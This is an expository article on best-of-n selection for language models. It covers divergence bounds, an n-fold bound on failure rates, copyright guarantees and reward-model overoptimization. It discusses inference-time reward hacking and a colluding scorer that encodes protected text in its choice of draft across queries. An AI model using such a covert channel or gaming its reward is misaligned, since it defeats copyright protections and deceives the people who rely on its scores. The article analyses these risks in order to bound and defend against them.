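The Rényi family includes KL divergence (as α approaches 1), ln(1 + chi-squared) (at α = 2) and max-divergence (as α grows without limit). The bound on max-divergence is ln n, or 4.16 for 64 draws. Total variation is the largest change that selection makes to the probability of any set of outputs. Mroueh's form of Hellinger distance ranges from 0 to 2.

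The last row is large because it averages over the base model's outputs, and selection makes most of those outputs extremely rare. A deployer reading a KL figure therefore needs to know which distribution it averages over. In work on best-of-n, this is nearly always the distribution after selection.

### Win rate

The win rate is how often the best of n draws beats a fresh single draw, with a tie counting as half a win. It is at most n/(n + 1). To see why, we can draw n + 1 outputs and set one aside as the opponent. If all the scores differ, each output is equally likely by symmetry to have the highest, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and the best of the other n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

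Ties lower the win rate. With two equally likely outputs and many draws, the system almost always serves the better one, but the opponent matches it half the time, so the win rate levels off at 75%. Beirami and colleagues show that the shortfall from n/(n + 1) is at most (n − 1)/2 times the probability that two draws are identical. The shortfall is therefore small whenever nδ is small, a condition that is easier to satisfy than the one for the KL formula.

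This limit applies when the same reward model is used both to select the best sample and to compare it with a single draw. For 64 draws the limit is 98.5%, but people preferred Nakano and colleagues' best-of-64 answers to single draws from the same model 68% of the time. Some of this gap comes from disagreement between people, since two labellers agreed on only 73% of comparisons. The rest comes from the reward model's errors in predicting human preferences.

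### How much reward each nat buys

Developers want high scores without moving far from the base model, so they compare methods by the score each achieves at a given KL divergence. The highest average score at a given divergence comes from multiplying the base probability of each output by e^(λ × score) and rescaling the results to sum to one. A larger λ gives a higher average score and a larger divergence. This distribution is the optimum for reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence.

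Best-of-n multiplies probabilities by n × v^(n−1), or equivalently n × e^((n−1) × ln v). This has the optimal form, with ln v as the score. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same multiplier for continuous scores and uses it to find when best-of-n matches the optimum.

Maximising the win rate means using v itself as the score, because an output at position v beats a fraction v of single draws. Near the top of the ranking, where almost all winners lie, ln v is close to v − 1. The constant −1 disappears when the probabilities are rescaled, so best-of-n nearly matches the optimum. When each output has a very small probability, the best achievable win rate at a KL divergence of 0.636 nats is 80.4%, and best-of-4 reaches 80.0%. At 3.17 nats, best-of-64 is within 0.001 percentage points of the optimum.

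Best-of-n and the optimum can produce quite different distributions while achieving almost the same win rate for a given divergence. Beirami and colleagues show this by plotting a model with three outputs, of probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

Best-of-n falls a little further short on the average score. Mroueh shows that if scores under the base model have tails no heavier than a bell curve with spread σ, no method can raise the average by more than σ × √(2 × KL). At 3.17 nats, that limit is 2.52σ. If the scores follow a bell curve, the optimal distribution reaches the limit, and best-of-64 gains about 2.34σ, or 93% of it.

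Trained models have often moved further from the starting model than best-of-n, in KL divergence, without giving better answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, summaries from reinforcement learning and from best-of-n were of similar quality at the same average reward, but the trained model had moved further. Nakano and colleagues stopped training their largest model when its KL divergence from the starting model was about 12 nats. People preferred its answers to the starting model's 58% of the time, compared with 68% for best-of-64, whose KL divergence was at most 3.17 nats. This comparison isn't entirely fair to reinforcement learning, because best-of-64 could visit many more websites before choosing, and the reward model had learned mainly from the kinds of answers that best-of-n selects among.

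### Why researchers read a small KL as preserved capabilities

Beirami and colleagues write that a small KL divergence implies the base model's capabilities are largely preserved. They suggest that risk-management teams could use the bound to ensure a deployed system does not drift too far from a safe reference model.

One reason to find 3.17 nats reassuring is that it covers a whole reply, so over 300 tokens it comes to about 0.01 nats per token. Another is that a small divergence limits how much behaviour can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of outputs changes by at most √(KL/2), so at 0.02 nats no behaviour can become more or less common by over 10 percentage points.

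At a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit on total variation above 1, which rules out nothing. The direct bound on total variation for 64 draws, 0.921, is not much better. When each output has only a small probability, the top 6.4% of the ranking supplies 98.5% of what users receive, and the rest of the ranking supplies 1.5%. Even with two draws, the frequency of some behaviour can change by 25 percentage points.

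Whether a capability survives selection therefore depends mostly on how it relates to the score. If the correctness of a reply's French is statistically independent of its reward, the covariance formula shows that selection leaves average correctness unchanged at any n. But if French replies get lower rewards, best-of-64 can almost eliminate them, even though its KL divergence is at most 3.17 nats. Rare failures need a separate bound because they have little effect on the KL divergence.

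## Turn the shift into a bound on failures

The most useful bound on rare failures follows from the fact that a system can serve an output only if the base model has drawn it, so the bound doesn't require a divergence.

### The n-fold bound

Suppose a base model fails with probability p on some prompt, and the system draws n outputs and serves one of them unchanged. If the user receives a failure, at least one of the n draws was a failure. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and each draw fails with probability p. Therefore

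probability of serving a failure ≤ n × p

The proof does not depend on the scorer, so the limit is the same for a reward model, a majority vote, a coin toss, or a scorer that an attacker built to find failures. For the running example, this confirms the earlier limit of 64 in a million, or one request in 15,625.

The same reasoning applies to a single output y, so s(y) is at most n × b(y). The max-divergence is therefore at most ln n for every rule that chooses among n draws. Vijayavallabh (2026) proves this general form in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* and notes that the inequality is old.

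If the draws are independent, the limit drops to 1 − (1 − p)^n, the chance that at least one draw is a failure. For 64 draws and a base rate of one in a million, this is 63.998 in a million instead of 64. The difference matters only when failures are common. At a base rate of 1%, the exact limit is 47% and the simple one is 64%.

A scorer that ranks every failure above every other output reaches the exact limit, so no factor smaller than n works for all scorers. Such a scorer can still have a low average error. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) gives an example in which a model has one safe output and one unsafe output, and the unsafe one has probability ε. The reward model's root-mean-square error is a constant times √ε, and the constant can be arbitrarily small. With ε at one in a million and the constant at 1, the error is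 a thousandth of a point, yet best-of-n returns the unsafe output every time the model draws it. The average error is tiny because the scorer is wrong only about an output that almost never appears. A low average error therefore doesn't justify replacing the factor of 64 with a smaller one.

### When the number of draws varies

Some systems keep drawing until they find an output they like. The factor is then the expected number of draws:

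probability of serving a failure ≤ (expected number of draws) × p

This follows from Wald's identity, a result about sums with a random number of terms. *K-Medians, Facility Location, and the Chernoff-Wald Bound* illustrates it with repeated rolls of a die. Each roll averages 3.5, so the expected total is 3.5 times the expected number of rolls, even if the total so far determines when to stop. Here the sum is the number of failures among the draws, so its expected value is p times the expected number of draws. The chance of serving a failure cannot exceed that expected value.

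For example, a deployer might draw eight outputs and draw 56 more only if none of the eight scores well. If 10% of runs need the extra draws, the expected number of draws is 8 + 0.1 × 56 = 13.6, and the limit is 13.6 in a million instead of 64. Hard prompts trigger the extra draws more often, so the deployer needs the expected number for the prompt that the guarantee covers, not an average over all traffic. A deployer who doesn't know that number can safely use the maximum of 64.

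The identity requires the system to decide whether to make each draw before looking at it. A system that starts 64 drafts in parallel and chooses among the first eight to finish has made 64 draws, not eight. Shorter drafts finish sooner, so if failures tend to be short, they will be over-represented among the first eight.

### What each divergence allows

A deployer may know only that the selected distribution is within a certain divergence of the base model. The deployer can then find the worst failure rate consistent with that by considering just two outcomes, failure and everything else. Vijayavallabh proves this for KL divergence, max-divergence and the measures between them. Grouping outputs into two classes never increases the divergence, and a distribution that scales the probabilities of all failures by one factor and those of all other outputs by another reaches this worst rate exactly.

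Let a be the failure probability after selection. The KL divergence of best-of-64 is at most 3.17 nats, so

a × ln(a/p) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)) ≤ 3.17

If p is one in a million, the largest a that satisfies this is about 0.27. From the KL divergence alone, the deployer can conclude only that at most about 27% of served outputs are failures.

The chi-squared divergence of best-of-64 is at most 31.25, by Mroueh's bound. For two outcomes this means

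(a − p)² / (p(1 − p)) ≤ 31.25

which gives a limit of 0.56%. Wachi and colleagues prove the same inequality for outputs that have passed a safety filter. It also follows from the covariance formula for averages after selection. The rise in the failure rate is the covariance between the selection ratio and an indicator that is 1 for failures and 0 otherwise, and a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, √31.25 and √(p(1 − p)).

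Max-divergence gives 64 × p, or 0.0064%. The three limits move further apart as failures get rarer:

| Base failure probability | Limit from KL divergence | Limit from chi-squared | Limit from max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 0.27 | 5.6 × 10^-3 | 6.4 × 10^-5 |
| 10^-9 | 0.18 | 1.8 × 10^-4 | 6.4 × 10^-8 |
| 10^-12 | 0.13 | 5.6 × 10^-6 | 6.4 × 10^-11 |

Making failures a million times rarer in the base model only halves the KL limit. The chi-squared limit falls in proportion to the square root of the base model's failure probability, and the max-divergence limit falls in proportion to that probability itself.

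The gap comes from how each measure treats a large ratio. In the worst case that the KL limit allows, failures become 272,000 times as likely. KL divergence takes the logarithm of each output's ratio, which is 12.5 for failures, and averages it over the outputs served. Failures make up 27% of these and contribute 3.4 nats. The remaining outputs have become slightly rarer and subtract 0.23, which leaves 3.17. Chi-squared squares the ratio, so the largest factor that fits within its limit of 31.25 is about 5,600. Max-divergence limits the ratio itself.

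Best-of-64 can make an outcome at most 64 times as likely, not 272,000 times. The 27% therefore shows how much information the deployer loses by keeping only the average log-ratio, not the deployer's actual risk. To prove a limit of 64 in a million from KL divergence alone, the deployer would need a divergence of about 0.0002 nats, but the formula gives 0.19 nats for just two draws.

KL divergence can still bound rare events if the log-ratio rarely rises far above its average. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, prove such a bound, with an extra term for the chance that the log-ratio does rise that far. For best-of-64, the log-ratio never exceeds ln 64, which is about one nat above the average that the formula gives, so this method gives the same factor of 64. A deployer who knows this maximum can use the n-fold bound directly.

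### Conditions

The proof needs each draw to come from the certified distribution, and the user to receive one of the draws unchanged. The draws should also be independent, although with a fixed number of draws, the factor of n holds without independence as long as each draw on its own follows the certified distribution. The exact limit 1 − (1 − p)^n requires independence. In practice, dependence often changes the distribution. For example, if a system shows the model its first draft and asks for a different one, the model writes the second draft from a new prompt.

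**Temperature.** A deployer who wants varied drafts may raise the temperature after the evaluation. In the customer-support example, the denial has probability 0.001 at temperature 0.5, so the chance of returning one from 64 drafts is at most 6.4%. At temperature 1, a denial is about 19 times as likely, and a scorer that favours denials will select one 71% of the time.

Lowering the temperature isn't always safe either. Vijayavallabh prompted Llama-3.1-70B, which has memorised much of a Harry Potter novel, with the first 100 tokens of each of 50 passages. The model reproduced text from 25 of the passages at temperature 1.0 and from 33 at 0.7.

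Some systems reword the prompt for each draft. The union bound still applies, but each draft has its own failure probability, and the bound is the sum of all 64 probabilities. One bad wording can account for most of that sum. With the earlier request about xenophobic attitudes, a system that used the worst rewording for a single draft could return a failure 28% of the time, although the original wording almost never fails.

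The amount of text reproduced also depends on prompt length. Given 20 tokens of each passage, Llama-3.1-70B reproduced text from one of the 50, but given 150 tokens it did so for 31. OLMo-2-13B reproduced text from six passages at 150 tokens and three at 200, so testing only the longest prompt would have understated the risk.

**Merged drafts.** If a model reads the 64 drafts and writes a new answer from them, the first step of the proof fails, because the user can receive text that isn't one of the drafts. Suppose one draft contains the first half of a dangerous procedure, another contains the second half, and the evaluator's test counts only the complete procedure as a failure. The base model might never produce the whole procedure in one output, so p and the bound of 64p would both be zero, yet the merged answer might contain it every time. The evaluator therefore has to certify the merged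 answers directly.

The n-fold bound still holds when a fixed program edits the one chosen draft, for example by trimming it or converting its format, provided that the evaluator ran the same program on the base model's outputs before counting failures.

### Near-access-freeness

Researchers have developed guarantees of this kind furthest for copyright. To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues turned this test into near-access-freeness, a condition on models. For each protected work, the condition requires a safe model trained without that work. A model is k-near-access-free if, on every prompt, its output distribution diverges from that of each safe model by at most k.

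With max-divergence measured in nats, the model then produces a text similar to the work at most e^k times as often as the safe model does. A model that has never had access to a long work is extremely unlikely to write it by chance, so the probability can remain negligible even when multiplied by a large factor. But the bound is relative to the safe model, so if the user pastes a work into the prompt and asks for a copy, the safe model will copy it too and the condition still holds.

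Vijayavallabh points out that a system which draws n outputs from a safe model and serves one of them meets this condition with k = ln n. This holds for any output length and any scorer, even one that has memorised the protected work.

### When a budget gives no protection

A work's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability under the safe model, determines whether a limit on divergence protects it. If a work has surprisal S, a system that always outputs it has a divergence of exactly S from the safe model. A limit of S or more therefore allows a system to reproduce the work every time. Vijayavallabh proves that this threshold is the same for KL divergence, max-divergence and every measure between them.

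Below the threshold, the measures give very different limits, as they did for rare failures. Under max-divergence, a budget of K limits the probability of outputting the work to e^(K − S), where S is the work's surprisal. Under KL divergence, the limit is only about K/S, so a system with a budget of S/2 could still output the work about half the time.

Vijayavallabh applied the threshold to anchored decoding, an existing copyright defence. The method starts from a safe model's probabilities at each token and moves them towards those of a stronger model that may have memorised protected text. It limits the divergence per token, so the total budget grows with the length of the output. The test used 758 passages from novels, and the median 50-token stretch had a surprisal of 159.8 nats. The table assumes outputs of up to 200 tokens and a prompt that contains the work's true preceding text.

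| Method | Budget for the whole output | Highest probability of the exact 50-token stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored decoding, 0.5 nats per token | 100 nats, KL | 63% |
| Anchored decoding, 3 nats per token | 600 nats, KL | 100% |
| Choosing among 8 safe drafts | 2.08 nats, max-divergence | 3 × 10^-69 |
| Choosing among 64 safe drafts | 4.16 nats, max-divergence | 3 × 10^-68 |

The anchored decoding paper uses 3 nats per token, and at that setting the budget exceeded the surprisal of every passage. Part of the contrast in the table comes from the type of divergence. A budget of 100 nats in max-divergence would have limited the probability of the stretch to about 10^-26.

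A system can have an empty guarantee without leaking. Across nine pairings of a safe model with a memorising one, copying began only when the budget per token reached 0.88 to 1.17 times the work's surprisal per token. The budget no longer gave any protection at that point, but anchored decoding had leaked little or nothing at lower settings.

Selection also limits capability, because it can only return what the safe model can write. The largest openly licensed model to pass Vijayavallabh's checks for memorised text was Comma-7B, which is far less capable than frontier models. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, selection got 19% right. Anchored decoding got 62% right, but only at a setting where it used the stronger model unchanged and its certificate guaranteed nothing.

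### Many queries

If users send m queries and each query gets its own n independent drafts, the probability of any particular sequence of responses rises by at most a factor of n per query, or n^m in total. The max-divergence of the whole conversation is therefore at most m ln n. Vijayavallabh proves that this holds even when users choose each query after reading the earlier responses.

With 64 drafts, the total passes 159.8 nats after 38 queries. Beyond that point, the guarantee doesn't rule out the 50-token stretch appearing in a set of responses taken together. The limit applies to the combined queries of everyone who might pool their responses, which for a public service means all its users.

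A failure that has to appear within one response is much less of a problem. Its probability over m queries is at most m × n × p, because one of the m × n drafts has to contain it. After 10,000 queries at 64 drafts each, the chance that at least one response contains the exact stretch is still below 10^-60. This calculation applies to the deployer in the running example, for whom a failure is a single harmful reply. In a million requests on the certified prompt, the expected number of failures is at most 64.

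*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) shows why the accumulated total matters. It constructs models that are near-access-free on every prompt, with k arbitrarily small, yet a user who sends enough queries can recover the entire training set with probability above 99%. Each response leaks a small amount, and the user combines the pieces.

With selection, the leak would have to come through the scorer. A scorer that has memorised a work and cooperates with a user can encode information in its choice of draft, up to six bits per response with 64 drafts. Vijayavallabh built a scorer that achieved 3.97 bits. At that rate, leaking a compressed 50-token stretch would take 357 responses. A more direct attack tried to extend memorised passages by one token per query. After 50 queries the guarantee had lapsed for 88 of the 100 passages, but the attack had reconstructed none of them, because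 the correct next token appeared among the 64 drafts only 12% of the time. The bound is therefore loose for this attack, but a better one could do more, so the system is not necessarily safe after 38 queries.

Vijayavallabh suggests that a deployer doesn't need the query limit if the scorer has no copy of the protected work and does not read the user's instructions. The deployer has to check separately that the scorer meets both conditions, because the mathematical bound is m ln n for every scorer. The scorer in Vijayavallabh's main experiments did not meet both conditions, and one that did improved quality much less.

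### Measured leakage

Vijayavallabh also tested how much protected text selection leaks in practice. The experiment used 100 protected passages and an adversarial scorer, which picked the draft to which a memorising model assigned the highest probability. It measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a passage's words that appear in nearly exact copied runs of at least 20 words. When the drafts came from safe models that had passed the checks, recall was zero for every number of drafts tested, up to 256. The memorising model alone had a recall of 0.39.

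This result depends on the safe models, not on selection. None of the drafts contained a copied run, so no scorer could have returned one. With 100 passages, the result shows only that at most 3% of such passages leak, at 95% confidence.

To test what happens when the safe model is unsafe, Vijayavallabh trained 12 models on the protected passages and counted outputs with a recall of at least 0.8. Six models never produced one in 25,600 drafts. For the other six, choosing the worst of 64 drafts raised the rate of copying by a factor of 1.0 to 7.0, well below the bound of 64. The sevenfold increase came from a model that copied one passage in 100 with a single draft and seven in 100 with the worst of 64. In a repeat with newly sampled drafts, the factors ranged from 1.0 to 3.0. Estimating the single-draft rate from all 25,600 drafts gives a steadier baseline, and the largest increase is then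 3.9-fold in the first run and about fivefold in the second.

These small factors are weak evidence about rare failures, because the copying was common and concentrated in a few passages. The model that copied most often did so in 10% of its draws, so its rate could not have risen more than tenfold. Its copies came from only 17 of the 100 passages, and it already copied in most of its draws for those passages, so selection had little room to raise the rate.

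Selection had a larger effect on a rarer event. Vijayavallabh gave a safe model the first half of each of 1,049 famous quotations still under copyright. A single draft completed the quotation about 0.03% of the time. A scorer that picked the quotation whenever it appeared among 64 drafts would have returned it for four of the 1,049, or 0.38%.

The quotations also show why evaluators need to define the failure set carefully. Every exact second half had a surprisal above ln 64, so the budget was below the threshold for all of them. But the test ignored capitals and punctuation, and the model wrote some version of those four quotations in 1.6% to 14.1% of its draws, so 64 × p is above 1 for each. The n-fold bound covers only the set of outputs the evaluator measured in the base model, so a limit on one exact string does not extend to its near copies.

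### Common failures and uncertain base rates

A factor of 64 may seem too large to be useful. If an evaluator has only 3,000 clean draws, meaning draws with no failures, the limit on the failure rate is 0.1% for the base model and 6.4% after best-of-64. To guarantee a failure rate of at most one in a million after best-of-64, the evaluator would need 192 million clean draws. If the base model fails more than once in 64 draws on average, n × p exceeds 100% and rules out nothing. The exact formula is barely better in that range, giving a limit of 96% for a base rate of 5%.

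For common failures, the limit is high because some scorer does reach 96%, so no bound that holds for every scorer can be lower. The deployer can draw fewer outputs, which lowers the limit to 34% for best-of-8, or count failures among the served outputs. Counting is easy when failures are common, since finding no failures in 300 served outputs limits the rate to 1% at 95% confidence. Counting becomes impractical for very rare failures, where the n-fold bound is most informative.

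When the base rate is uncertain, the deployer has to multiply the upper confidence limit on that rate, not the observed rate of zero. The bound is proportional to this limit, so if the true base rate is ten times the limit, the failure rate after selection can be as high as 640 in a million instead of 64. To claim less than 64 in a million without more evidence about the base model, the deployer has to show that the scorer does not favour failures.

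## Check whether the scorer favours failures

The failure rate reaches 64 in a million only if the scorer ranks every failure above every acceptable output. A scorer that ranks failures low makes the system safer than the base model. To find out which effect a particular scorer has, the deployer has to check where it ranks failures.

### Weight each failure by its rank

The rank of an output, u, is the share of base-model draws that score below it, so the highest-scoring outputs have ranks near 1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n × u^(n−1). If f(u) is the fraction of outputs at rank u that are failures, then

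failure rate after selection = ∫ f(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to u = 1

The base failure rate is the same integral without the factor n × u^(n−1). Suppose the base model fails 0.1% of the time and the system serves the best of 64 draws.

| Where the failures rank | Change in their probability | Failure rate after selection |
|---|---|---|
| All at the top | × 62 | 6.2% |
| Close to rank 0.99 | × 34 | 3.4% |
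| Close to rank 0.95 | × 2.5 | 0.25% |
| Spread evenly | × 1 | 0.1% |
| Close to rank 0.90 | × 0.084 | 0.0084% |
| All at the bottom | almost × 0 | effectively zero (10^-192) |

The first and last rows use the earlier formulas for the worst and best possible scorers, 1 − (1 − p)^n and p^n.

A scorer can be accurate overall and still make failures more common. Suppose it puts 95% of the failures at the very bottom and 5% at the very top. Given one failure and one acceptable output, it ranks the acceptable one higher about 95% of the time. But best-of-64 raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.32%, because the few failures at the top become about 64 times as likely. With 64 draws, selection stops reducing the failure rate once about one failure in 64 ranks at the top.

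The effect also depends on the number of draws, so a measurement at one value of n can't be used for another. Failures close to rank 0.99 become 34 times as likely with 64 draws and 37 times as likely with 100. With 1,000 draws they become 23 times rarer, because another draw nearly always outranks them.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

A score combines true quality with some error, so a winning score partly reflects luck. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to an auction, where the winner tends to have overestimated the item's value. Drawing more samples creates more chances for an overestimate.

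Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V / (V + E)

Here V and E are the variances of quality and of the error. If they are equal, half of the top-scoring output's lead over the average output is error. Quality still rises with the score, but half as fast, so drawing more samples never does harm in this case.

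Overoptimization means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality falls while the score keeps rising. It happens only when the score's errors are worse than normally distributed noise, for example when errors near the top of the ranking are unusually large or unusually common among bad outputs.

### Light and heavy tails

For example, suppose quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score equals quality, except that a glitch adds a random bonus of between 100 and 1,000 points to one draw in 10,000, regardless of the draw's quality.

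| Draws (n) | Served outputs with a glitch | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 64 | 0.64% | 2.33 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | about 0 |

With 100,000 draws, the selected output is on average no better for the user than a single random draw. With 64 draws, average quality looks excellent, but glitched outputs are already 64 times as common as in the base model. If those outputs are the failures, a deployer who tracks only average quality will miss the increase.

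Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Incomes and financial returns are examples, while a bell curve is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, which is close to what best-of-n serves, and raise the threshold without limit. They assume that error and quality are independent.

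If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the highest-scoring outputs falls back to the base model's average. This is because a very high score usually comes from one enormous error, which carries no information about quality. If the error's tail falls off as fast as a bell curve's and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit, because a very high score usually means that the output is good and the error is also fairly large.

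Even when the scorer's errors have light tails, selection can fail if error and quality are related. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard bell curve and the scorer is exactly right about outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean. For the mediocre outputs in between, it adds a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores almost all go to mediocre outputs, because a mediocre output with a large positive error can outscore an excellent one.

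Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. It was unclear whether its scores for 30,000 random token sequences were heavy-tailed, but a smaller model's scores looked light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards found only modest rewards. This is some evidence against heavy tails in those models, but 16,000 samples would probably contain no example of a glitch that affects one output in a million.

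Gao and colleagues found overoptimization in their experiments, which would not happen if the scorer's errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, as in their example with mediocre outputs. A deployer who finds light-tailed scores should therefore still check what kinds of output score highest.

### How quality changes with more draws

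Gao and colleagues made the standard early measurements on models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

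For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n for n draws. The researchers chose this form using data up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted a run with up to 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. A proxy whose gold score peaks at 64 draws would therefore not lose its entire gain until about 890,000 draws. Larger proxies gave higher peaks, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

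In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models to study how the peak depends on the proxy's training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score rose in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. With noise-free labels, this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation, though ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

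The logarithm grows slowly, so 500 times as much data raises √(ln M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model with bell-curve rewards, that the gain is at most

σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and ln(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the fraction of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n grows like ln n, draws beyond roughly the number of relevant comparisons bring no further gain in this model and risk overoptimization. A deployer who knows how little data a reward model had therefore has a reason to keep n small.

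Both studies measured the average gold score. As the glitch example shows, a rare failure can become much more common while that average is still rising, so the peak of the curve is a poor guide to how many draws are safe. The peak shows only where further draws begin to lower average quality.

### What small average errors allow

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a limit on the damage from the scorer's mean squared error on base-model outputs, ε². They compare best-of-n with some better model and bound how far its average true reward can fall short. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

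C/n + √(n × ε²)

The coverage coefficient, C, measures how rarely the base model produces the better model's outputs. It is the ratio of an output's probability under the better model to its probability under the base model, averaged over the better model's outputs. If 2% of the base model's answers are right and the better model gives only those answers, in the same proportions, C is 50. The system then needs well over 50 draws to be confident of including a right answer.

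The other term grows with n. Selection can make any output at most n times as likely, so the root-mean-square error over served outputs is at most √n × ε. If the scorer is typically off by 0.01, the term is 0.08 at 64 draws and reaches 1 at 10,000, where the bound is uninformative. Huang and colleagues prove that losses of this size occur in some cases. In those cases, as in Wachi and colleagues' example with one unsafe output, the scorer's errors are on outputs that the base model rarely produces.

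In their experiments, the same selection rule helped or harmed depending on the scorer. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and compared the best of 8,192 with a single draw. The table shows the relative change in the share of correct answers for four reward models, from smallest to largest, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a harder set.

| Base model and test | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
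|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20.1% | +47.5% | +133.1% | +102.1% |

With OASST as the scorer, accuracy on GSM8K rose at first as the number of draws grew, then fell below that of a single draw. To see why the scorers differed, Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of right and wrong answers to one GSM8K question. With ArmoRM, the highest-scoring answer was right, so best-of-n with enough draws would always answer that question correctly.

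### When decline is inevitable

As n grows, the winning samples come from an ever thinner slice at the top of the ranking. If quality falls towards the very top, average quality will therefore eventually decline. Khalaf and colleagues prove that average quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It can improve throughout, decline throughout, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve.

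They state this for any bounded measure of quality, but the theorem also requires that quality switch between rising and falling at most once along the ranking. Suppose 1% of draws are failures close to rank 0.2 and another 0.01% are failures close to rank 0.99. The failure rate is 1.01% for a single draw, 0.09% for the best of 10, 0.37% for the best of 100 and 0.0004% for the best of 1,000. A deployer who stopped testing at 10 draws would expect further improvement, but the failure rate would roughly quadruple at 100 draws.

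Khalaf and colleagues show that a small amount of misranking can cause a loss. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and built a score that matched true quality except in the top 5%, where it reversed the order. From about 50 draws, a softened rule that does not always pick the top-scoring response achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on comparisons labelled by a stronger one, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used them to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some of these runs, true quality rose and then fell with more draws, even though no one had built the misranking into the scores.

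### Unsafe actions by a simulated robot

Most of this evidence concerns average quality or wrong answers, but Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted safety violations directly in a study of best-of-n selection for robots. Their base model controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. At each decision, it proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier simulates each sequence and scores it for safety and progress, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one.

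The researchers ran 60 tasks ten times each, some near simulated human hands. They gave the verifier one of three errors. It misjudged object positions by about 10 cm in each direction, simulated an arm that responded too weakly to commands, or simulated one that responded too strongly. The robot itself moved according to the correct simulation.

| | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a violation |
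|---|---|---|
| Single proposal | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, flawed verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Overall, selection with a flawed verifier reduced violations slightly, but some groups of tasks became more dangerous. On the hardest tasks near human hands, with the arm simulated as too responsive, violations rose from 10% at 30 proposals to 18% at 75, and safe completions fell from 82% to 70%. Khattar and colleagues chose this group after seeing the results, so the size of the change may be partly due to chance. When they extended the comparison to 18 runs per task, violations still rose, from 13% to 20%.

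They also counted decisions in which the robot made an unsafe movement that the verifier had predicted to be safe. As the number of proposals increased from 5 to 75, these decisions rose from 17 to 50 with the weak-arm error and from 16 to 42 with the strong-arm error, while the total number of decisions stayed almost the same. More proposals gave the verifier more chances to overrate a dangerous movement. The total number of violations can hide this increase, because selection also removes dangerous movements that the verifier recognises.

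### The case for best-of-n

If the scorer ranks failures low, selection is an easy way to improve safety. The perfect verifier more than halved the robot's violations, and the better reward models more than doubled Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH. Huang and colleagues conclude that when every answer is either right or wrong, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does nearly as well as any selection method can.

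Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, extend this defence to open-ended tasks. They argue that numerical rewards mean little when people only compare answers in pairs, so they judge a system by its win rate against single draws. They judge a scorer by its pairwise error, the chance that its ranking of two base-model draws differs from the true ranking. A tie in only one of the rankings counts as half an error. They prove that, with a well-chosen n, best-of-n has a guarantee within a logarithmic factor of the best that any method using the same samples and scores can offer.

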